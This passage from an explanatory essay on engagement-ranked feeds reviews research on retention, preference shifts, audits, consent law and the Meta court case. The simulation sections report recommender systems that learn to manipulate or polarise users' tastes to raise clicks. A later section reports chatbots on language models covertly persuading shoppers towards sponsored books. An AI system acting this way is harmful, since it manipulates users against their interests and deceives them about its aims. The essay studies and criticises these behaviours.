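Whether platforms go further depends largely on whether people keep coming back, which is called retention. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement raises retention. They also found that adding measures of quality can raise it further, though the gain may take a long time to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed most of its quality measures for a random group of users, who were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years.

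Most tests of a new feature last a week or two, so a company that relied on them would have kept the trashy videos. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024).

In the same interview, the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray made the best case for treating retention as a sign of value. He argued that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. This is more convincing than the same argument about a single evening, because in two years of visits Ruth has had plenty of chances to notice if she regretted them. But a habit or a collective trap would also keep her coming back for years.

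In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys about individual items improve retention. Meta has since supplied some. It trained a model to predict how people would answer its survey question about their interests, then moved videos up or down the Reels feed accordingly. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too, but doesn't say by how much.

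*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from a second project at Meta, compared three survey questions, each with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers from people in 18 countries. One asked whether a video matched the person's interests, one whether it was worth their time, and one how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. Answers to the last question best predicted who would return the next day, and the other two added almost nothing to the prediction. When Meta used predicted answers to that question in ranking for two weeks, visits per user rose by about 0.03%. People also reported fewer posts and tapped "not interested" less often.

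These results suggest that a platform can please its users a little more without losing them. They are weaker evidence that it is giving people what they want, because the question Meta found most useful asks users to predict their own behaviour. Ruth may answer "very likely" because she loved the video, or because she knows she will be back tomorrow night even if she has promised herself she won't. "Was this video worth your time?" comes much closer to asking whether she is glad she watched. But a company that selects its questions by how well they predict return visits would have little reason to keep that one.

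## Can the system change what people want?

Surveys and paid breaks from an app can help show whether a feed gives people what they want now, but a feed can also change what they want. If an app suggests a chess video to Ruth and this leads her to join a chess club a month later, the app has caused a preference shift, which she is probably glad of. Critics worry about a system that scores higher by shifting people's tastes in whichever direction makes its target easier to reach.

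### How changing Ruth can pay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. In news recommendation, they would call the second a form of cheating, because the system alters the task instead of solving it.

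Some tastes bring more engagement than others, perhaps because the platform has more videos to satisfy them, or because people with one strong interest click more reliably than people with several mild ones. What people watch also influences what they want to watch next. A system trained on total engagement over many visits is therefore rewarded for showing a video that moves someone towards a taste that brings more engagement, even if few people clicked on that video at the time. Training makes the system more likely to show such videos, although no engineer asked for this.

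Suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of watching a gardening video on any night (these numbers are invented). She has only a 40% chance of watching a video about a celebrity feud tonight, but if she watches it, she will be drawn into the story and have a 90% chance of watching a second feud video tomorrow.

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Expected views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening both nights | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
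| Feud both nights | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that considers only the next click chooses gardening tonight, faces the same choice tomorrow, and chooses gardening again. One that adds up both nights chooses the feud. Engineers can set how much the future counts with a number between 0 and 1, called a discount factor and written γ:

score = expected views tonight + γ × expected views tomorrow

With γ at 0, only tonight counts. The feud brings more views once γ is above two-thirds, because 0.4 + 0.9γ is then more than 0.6 + 0.6γ. Its advantage grows over a longer period. Over ten nights with no discount, the feud brings 8.5 views and gardening brings 6. The calculation doesn't include whether Ruth is better off for following the feud. The result would be the same if the video had introduced her to opera and she had grown to love it.

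A system that maximises only the next click isn't optimised to shape Ruth's future tastes, but it can still change them as a side effect. If it shows her gardening videos every night, she may become fonder of gardening.

It is also hard to tell whether the system has changed someone's taste or only detected one they already had, because their clicks would look much the same either way. Suppose the app promotes poetry for two weeks and Ruth keeps watching it afterwards. The promotion may have given her a new taste or, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains, it may only have corrected the system's underestimate of her interest.

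### Tests on simulated users

The best-known evidence that learning systems will take such opportunities comes from simulations published between 2020 and 2022.

Krueger and colleagues gave a simple program an option that lost it half a point immediately but gained it a whole point on the next turn. They trained it only on immediate reward, and it learned to refuse the option, as expected. Then they ran many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many programs now accepted the option even though the reward hadn't changed, probably because those that had accepted it earlier were receiving the extra point when the programs were compared. Platforms' live experiments select rankings in a similar way if they run for several weeks.

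Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its readers became more interested in whatever kind of article the recommender put at the top, and they visited more often if they liked that kind. Recommenders selected by the same copying process predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. The researchers tried moving each recommender between separate groups of readers, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

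The simulation assumes that every top article raises readers' interest in its topic. It shows that a training method can amplify this influence, but not how strong the influence is on real readers.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this problem user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. In the example, choosing the feud counts as tampering because the system would have chosen gardening if its recommendations could not change what Ruth wanted.

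One simulation had five invented users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The recommender system used reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over 30 recommendations per user. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each time the system showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

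With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their politics. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with the two sides swapped. To the centrist user, whose views it could not shift, it recommended what they already liked.

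A much cruder method got about as many clicks. It recommended sources at random for the first ten turns and then stuck with the one that had done best. The system ended up tampering even though it could have done about as well without a deliberate strategy of polarising people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the rule that opposing articles polarise people, citing experiments in which this happened. They left out everything else that might change someone's mind, such as a conversation with a friend. Their result shows that a standard learning method can find and use such a rule if it exists, but not that real feeds contain one or that a system could find it among millions of videos and users.

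### Putting a price on preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone launches it. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how those users' tastes would develop under a different system. They judged the changes by comparing the predicted tastes with two "safe" alternatives: the tastes users started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

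unwanted shift = value of the chosen items by the user's actual tastes − value of the same items by the "safe" tastes

This table gives their total scores for the same choices, judged in three ways.

| System | By actual tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Considers the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
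| Considers the long term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest of the three on the usual measure, which is engagement under people's actual tastes. But judged by the tastes people started with, the choices they ended up making had slightly negative value. The next-choice system also shifted people's tastes, but by less.

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term system. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because its training rewarded it for those scores.

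The simulated users moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, to give the long-term system an incentive to push users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that not every real service will have such an incentive. Their comparison also depends on which shifts in taste count as safe. A random feed influences people too, and a system that kept Ruth's tastes exactly as they were would never have shown her chess.

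*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting both how far a person's preferences may move at each step and how far they may move in total over a longer period. It measures both against how the person would have developed under some other system, and accepts that the right comparison varies with culture and stage of life. Somebody would still have to choose the comparison and the limits, and if the platform did, Ruth would have no more say than she has now.

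Users may be able to limit how far recommendations shift their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations for this reason. Under certain conditions, they do better by adjusting how much they ignore over time, even though they consume less. But to do this, they have to notice that their opinions are drifting, which is harder than noticing that they have stayed up late.

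Companies have kept working on long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender for "pins", as Pinterest calls its posts. The engineers trained the system on early signs that users would return, so that they didn't have to wait for the return visits themselves. One of these signs was what they call a "rabbit hole", apparently a run of pins in which each leads to the next. Engagement and retention rose in live tests. This doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, but live systems now have the kind of target that looked risky in the simulations.

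### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether a feed changes real people. They randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

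| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

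Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one raised engagement and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. If views followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had switched would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who had kept the chronological feed about 53 times in 100. The change in views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any of these outcomes.

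Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose posts made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. Some people who had switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Anyone who then went back to the chronological feed would still follow those activists and so still see their posts. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

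Most of the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, so they may also have reacted differently. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

People can follow more accounts without changing what they want. Ruth might follow an activist in the second week, lose interest by the sixth, and keep getting the posts because she never unfollows. Or she might have always liked that kind of post and only just heard of the activist. The changed answers about Trump and Zelensky are better evidence that the feed changed people, although they concern opinions rather than tastes in videos.

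The experiment also didn't test for user tampering. X may have promoted conservative activists' posts simply because people clicked on them. To show tampering, researchers would need evidence that the system chose those posts because of how they would change users' later behaviour.

X has since rebuilt its ranking, so these results may not apply to its current feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a later study that used 120 automated accounts during the 2024 election. That study found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them. It measured what X showed and didn't test whether anyone's views changed.

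### Experiments that found no change in attitudes

In 2020, Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment only tested turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it, so it is weaker evidence that ranking doesn't influence opinions than many people took it to be. Turning off the algorithm on X had no clear effect either. Any earlier effect of the algorithm may have persisted through the accounts people had already followed.

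*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split.

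The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. They raised the proportion of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. They hardly changed people's attitudes. Most of the effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so the experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over months. Liu and colleagues reply that many experiments have changed attitudes with far less exposure; the median in those they reviewed was 101 seconds. Their own method could also detect persuasion, since the side taken in the first video affected moderates' attitudes. But people on X had seven weeks of exposure, saw a wider range of topics, and could follow accounts that kept supplying similar posts. The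 two results are compatible if a feed influences people mostly by changing what they see day after day.

### Do recommendations lead people down a rabbit hole?

A common worry is that recommendations draw people step by step towards extremism. Liu and colleagues distinguish this "rabbit hole", in which videos become more extreme over time, from a "filter bubble", in which people mostly see videos from their own side. In their fourth experiment, they assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and others a series that stayed at the same level. Again they found no substantial effect on attitudes.

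Whether YouTube recommends such a series is a separate question, which researchers often study with audits. They set up automated accounts that watch and click according to fixed rules, then record what the platform recommends. Early audits found that following YouTube's recommendations could lead to more extreme videos, and YouTube substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, partly for this reason. A later audit with 100,000 automated accounts found that recommendations did become more extreme, but only slightly.

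Studies that tracked real people's viewing over many months found less to worry about. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on, and their viewing of these videos closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the internet.

These results can disagree because the two kinds of study measure different things. An audit records what the platform offers to an invented user, who may have watched far more extreme videos than almost anyone does and who never gets bored, searches or leaves. A study of real viewing records what people chose, but not what they turned down or what they would have watched without recommendations. Suppose 20% of the videos watched by an automated account that always takes the top suggestion are extreme. If a real person with the same history would have watched 30% by choosing freely, following the recommendations would make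 that person's viewing less extreme.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison using viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos as a real person. One then watched that person's next 60, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations. On average, those three watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the home page.

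More recent audits don't show a general slide towards extremes either. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran groups of 1,000 automated YouTube accounts through 30 rounds of recommendations. In one example, the share of recommended videos that were violent, sexual or hateful rose by only 0.6 percentage points without intervention. On a platform of YouTube's size, that could still mean a lot of harmful videos.

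On TikTok, the direction in which recommendations drift depends on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). TikTok tended to steer accounts away from disputes over vaccines and climate change, but it reinforced an interest in American politics. Political recommendations drifted towards videos opposing the right, whereas audits around the 2024 election had found a push towards the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) had warned that such findings are hard to reproduce and don't stay valid for long.

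Their accounts watched every matching video to the end, liked and bookmarked it, and skipped everything else. Few people are so consistent, and this matters because likes strongly affect TikTok's recommendations. An earlier analysis of TikTok data, cited in *AutoLike* (2025), found that 30% to 50% of videos were personalised, and that likes and follows led to the most personalisation.

An automated account also has no tastes to change, so even a perfect audit could reveal only what a platform shows people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues make their test more realistic by copying people's viewing histories, but they treat what each person went on to watch as that person's own preference. If years of recommendations had gradually given someone a taste for far-right videos, they would count that taste as the viewer's own, and YouTube's current suggestions would look moderate by comparison.

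## Did users agree to this, and do they know it happens?

People can agree to have their tastes changed, as when someone takes a classical music course hoping to come to love Brahms. Whether Ruth has agreed to anything similar with a video app depends on what she was asked and what she understood when she answered.

### What a new user says yes to

When Ruth accepts an app's terms of service, she enters a contract with the company. When she consents to data use, she lets the company collect information about her, such as her viewing history, for certain purposes. To agree to be persuaded, she would separately have to accept that the app will choose videos partly to keep her watching, perhaps for longer than she intended.

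New users have to accept YouTube's terms to get an account, and during set-up YouTube also asks about their data, including whether to save their history. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the network of digital rights groups submitted to the Belgian regulator, says the set-up screens never mention that users could have recommendations that don't use their history. Users who don't know about that option can hardly have turned it down. None of the screens EDRi describes asks users whether they want an app that tries to keep them watching.

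People rarely read the terms they accept, so their acceptance is very weak evidence of what they want. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a social network that didn't exist. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses that included one requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

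The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, holds consent to data use to a higher standard, requiring it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Fabbri (2026) argues in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* that recommendations can comply with this law because people often consent to profiling when they accept a platform's terms. That may settle whether the company can use Ruth's data, but not whether she agreed to a ranking meant to keep her watching.

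Users can be given a clear choice about their data without being asked whether they want a feed that maximises engagement. For example, Meta promised to give EU users a new choice from January 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads under DMA*. They could share all their data and see fully personalised advertisements, or share less and see less personalised ones.

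### What people know about their feeds

In an early study published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know an algorithm decided which posts they saw. Some had thought that friends whose posts never appeared were deliberately hiding those posts from them. When the researchers showed participants the posts Facebook had withheld, those who hadn't known about the algorithm were surprised and angry. By the end of the study, though, most participants were satisfied with their feeds.

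Forty people are too few to estimate what the public knew, but larger, later surveys also found a lot of confusion. In 2018, 53% of American Facebook users told the Pew Research Center that they didn't understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. In a Norwegian survey that Anne-Britt Gran and colleagues published in 2020, 61% of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms.

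Awareness has very probably risen since then. People could mistake a feed of friends' posts for everything their friends had written, but a feed full of strangers' videos makes it fairly obvious that something is choosing them. In the 2024 music player experiment, nearly half of the participants said they changed their behaviour in everyday life to influence later recommendations, so they must have known that the software was learning from them.

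But someone can know that a feed is ranked, and even that it learns from their behaviour, without knowing what the ranking is meant to maximise. Ruth may wrongly assume that the app tries to pick videos she will be glad to have seen, and on some definitions that mistake is enough to make the app's influence manipulative.

Official explanations don't make this much clearer. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, which few people read. Meta also publishes "system cards" about its ranking. Fabbri counted 442 signals in the material on Instagram but found no explanation of how much each one matters. Ruth could learn from this material that Instagram records how long she watches, but not whether her watch time counts for more than all the other signals combined.

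### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Article 27 requires a platform with several options to let people switch at any time, and to make the switch "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

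The DSA doesn't require platforms to make the option without profiling the default, or to stop maximising engagement when a user chooses it. If Ruth chose it, a platform could still try to keep her watching by playing the day's most-watched videos one after another, without using her history.

The platforms began to introduce options for turning off personalised recommendations in the summer of 2023. On LinkedIn, people can select "Most recent first" above the feed or make the choice permanent in the settings, according to Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, gives this design five out of five for usability. On TikTok, people have to open the settings, then "Content preferences", and switch off "Personalised feeds". YouTube has no separate switch, so people have to turn off their viewing history to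 get recommendations without profiling.

The DSA also requires these platforms to hire independent auditors. In the 2024 reports, the accounting firm EY approved Instagram's and YouTube's user controls, while its competitor KPMG found that TikTok's fell short. Fabbri compared the controls and found only marginal differences, so the different verdicts may be due more to how each firm read the law than to the platforms themselves. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), EY wrote that Facebook users could reach and change their preferred option directly and easily, and its report on Instagram was nearly identical. A Dutch court later reached the opposite conclusion about both services.

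### Why people stay with the default

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how many Europeans use these options. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would, among other things, measure how often people switch to a feed without profiling. The closest figure comes from the 2023 American experiment on X, where about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed. However, they were active users who had volunteered for a study, and X put the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen. The share is probably much lower where people have to search the settings.

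Defaults have a strong effect even when much more is at stake. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of people with similar time at the company who had to sign up themselves, although both groups could join or leave. Some people put off the decision, and others take the default as advice.

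On a video app, Ruth may not even know she has a choice. EDRi found that switching off profiling on YouTube took at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app, and that none of the screens mentioned that option. The app only lets her "pause" her history, which sounds temporary, with a warning that this may limit personalised features across Google's services. Turning the history back on takes two clicks from the home page.

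She also gets a worse product. Without a viewing history, she can't easily find a video she watched last week, and her home page is blank apart from a prompt to turn the history back on. YouTube still suggests videos beside the one she is watching, apparently without profiling, so it could presumably suggest some on the home page too. An empty page may suit someone who wants to watch less, but it doesn't help someone who wants suggestions chosen in another way. EDRi is a campaign group arguing against Google, and EY had accepted turning off the history as a way of meeting Article 38. Still, anyone with an account can check EDRi's count of the steps.

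If a setting resets itself, opting out also takes repeated effort. Suppose Ruth opens an app ten times a day and has to select the chronological feed each time. If she remembers 90% of the time, she has a 35% chance of avoiding the profiled feed all day (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

She may also see no reason to bother. She would notice a fraudulent charge on her bank statement, but nothing shows her how much longer she watched because of the ranking. Nor can people easily compare themselves with an accepted standard of harm. Sinders and Gad el Rab (2026), in *Exploratory study of Addicting Design*, note that "digital addiction" has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria. They recommend that regulation focus more on autonomy and consent, in which case regulators would not have to show that somebody is ill.

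### A choice that didn't last

Until January 2026, Facebook and Instagram quietly switched Dutch users who had chosen a chronological feed back to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved between sections such as the home page and Reels. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom then took Meta to court in Amsterdam, asking for a ruling before the Dutch election that October.

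It won on 2 October 2025. The court reasoned that people have to deliberately select a feed without profiling, so moving to another part of the app can't count as a decision to give it up. The court also said that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. It ordered Meta to preserve people's choices and to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, in Reels on both services, and on Instagram's home page on Android.

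Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should apply only until the election. The courts gave it until the end of the year, and it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Roughly 4% of users were not due to get them until mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders against Meta in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. The first court had set a penalty of €100,000 for each day that Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million, which Meta would have reached after 50 days. The appeal judges thought that maximum was too weak an incentive and doubled it to €10 million, about half an hour's revenue for Meta. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

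Bits of Freedom argued that a small downward arrow beside "For you" doesn't make it clear enough that Instagram has another feed. The judges rejected this argument, saying that people recognise the arrow as the sign of a menu. People probably do recognise it, but someone who has never heard of a feed without profiling has little reason to open the menu.

Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders. Meta often shows different versions of its apps to different groups of users, so when the testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach. On 26 August 2026, Bits of Freedom concluded in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders, though it still questioned whether Meta had done so on time.

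By then, Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In the appeal, Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA, but it told the judges that it still disagreed and would contest the finding in separate, full proceedings. The orders protect only Dutch users. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins at the Supreme Court, it may go back to giving Dutch users the same version as the rest of the EU.

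### Does it help to be told?

A law could require platforms to tell users plainly that the platform is trying to influence them, but an experiment on shopping with AI chatbots suggests that this might not protect them much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would have a 20% chance of picking one. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading language models.

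| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed them first in a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

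To calculate the detection score, each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias, and these scores are then averaged. The result may understate how much the group that saw labels understood, because some of them may not have thought of an openly labelled book as a sign of bias.

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with both the label and the warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error that Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could be from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. So disclosure may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who received it still chose a sponsored book.

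Participants may simply have liked the books. They could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. A few people evidently felt misled, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

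Only part of this applies to feeds. A chatbot can ask Ruth what she likes and then argue for a particular book, while a feed influences her mostly through what it shows her. The two groups in which the system only changed the order of the books are closer to a feed. The effect in those groups was small, and the search result was barely above chance. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a label in those groups, so we don't know whether one would have made a difference.

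Ranking can still matter much more in a feed than it did in this search page. Ruth chose one book, but on a video app she makes hundreds of small choices in an evening, and the app learns from each. Ranking would also be harder to label in a feed. A shop can mark the one book in five that someone paid to promote, but a recommender system picks nearly everything in a feed, so every video would carry the same label and people would soon stop noticing it. Even so, it seems likely that people using a feed can also know about an influence and still go along with it.

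Teaching people how the technology works may do more than labelling it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played a game in which they acted as a language model in training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them for a charitable donation, asked them for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. Among the 274 participants, those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the players would be. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. This experiment also tested persuasion by chatbots, not by recommender systems that maximise engagement.

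The study by Eslami and colleagues offers limited evidence about feeds. When the researchers contacted participants again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before they learned about the algorithm. They felt more in control and used Facebook more actively. But the researchers had told them that Facebook ranked their posts, not that it did so to keep them there. A better test would show half of an app's users a plain sentence about the ranking's goal whenever they opened the app, then compare how long both groups stayed and how many changed their settings.

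### Does staying count as consent?

A platform could reply that none of this matters much, because nobody has to use a video app. If Ruth dislikes how the app works, she can delete it, so by coming back she accepts how it works, whether or not she read the terms when she signed up.

Philosophers call this tacit consent, and they have argued about it for centuries in connection with governments. David Hume objected in 1748 that staying in a country no more shows consent to its government than staying on a ship shows consent to the captain's authority, when a man was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving an app is far easier, and adults do it all the time. We also accept plenty of other things by staying, such as the music in a café.

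The reply is strongest for people who know what the feed is for and have a decent alternative. Eslami and colleagues' participants partly fit this description, since most of them learned about the ranking and stayed. The reply is weaker for someone who thinks the app is designed to show her things she will be glad to have seen, because she is accepting a different service from the one she gets. People who do know what the feed is for may also stay without endorsing it, as did the American students who used TikTok but would have paid to have everyone at their university quit.

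People may also find it hard to stop watching. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among TikTok's addictive features. If such features make it harder for people to leave, staying is poor evidence that they agree. But the Commission's finding is preliminary, and most people do eventually stop watching.

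The Dutch case is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. Some Facebook and Instagram users had found and selected the chronological feed, and Meta put them back on the profiled one. They kept using the apps when in principle they could have left, but Meta can't treat that as consent to profiling they had just refused.

Fewer people are comfortable with profiling than their use of these services suggests. In an older poll of EU citizens, reported in The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*, 55% expressed significant discomfort with it. Campaigners released the poll alongside a call for the EU to act. The poll can't show how many people would switch away from profiling, because people often keep choosing things they say they dislike.

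When people sign up, platforms could ask them to choose between a feed that learns from their behaviour to keep them watching and one that shows new videos from channels they follow. Neither option would be selected in advance, and people could easily switch later. Many might well pick the first, and the platform would then have a much better claim to their consent than it gets when they tick a box without reading the terms.

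## Do the platforms' own controls work?

If Ruth dislikes her feed but wants to keep the app, she can tap "not interested", clear her history, set a daily limit or, on some apps, type what she would like to see. Companies often cite these controls when critics say that users have no say over their feeds.

### What each control changes

| Acts on | Examples | What the software does | What stays the same |
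|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | "Not interested", dislike, "don't recommend channel" | Hides the video or channel, and may lower the scores of similar videos | Ruth's record of watching similar videos |
| History | Deleting a video, resetting the feed | Stops using those past actions to make predictions | The habits behind those actions |
| Topics | Sliders, keyword filters | Shows less of a subject, or hides posts containing a word | The same subject under other names |
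| Requests in words | "Fewer diet videos, but keep the recipes" | Turns the sentence into subjects to raise or lower | Usually, the goal of the ranking |
| Time | Break reminders, daily limits | Interrupts the feed | The ranking itself |

Some controls work as filters and others as signals. A filter removes items before the system ranks anything. If a user tells YouTube not to recommend a channel, YouTube should stop recommending its videos, even if the system predicts that the user would watch them for a long time. A signal is one of many inputs to the ranking, so strong evidence of interest can outweigh it. "Not interested" works as both, since it hides the selected video but is only a signal about similar ones.

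Keyword filters are among the most common controls on short-video platforms, according to Fabbri. They block videos that match a keyword but miss others on the same subject, so a filter for "diet" won't catch a video called "what I eat in a day". The topic sliders that TikTok introduced in 2025 cover a subject more broadly, but TikTok said they would change how often the subject appears, not remove it.

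Resetting a feed deletes the evidence of what Ruth watches but doesn't change her habits. If she lingers on diet videos that evening, the app will quickly detect the same interest again. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) notes that TikTok prides itself on tailoring a feed within minutes. The model is also trained on the viewing histories of millions of other people, which show that someone who watches one diet video to the end will probably watch another, and Ruth can't delete those histories.

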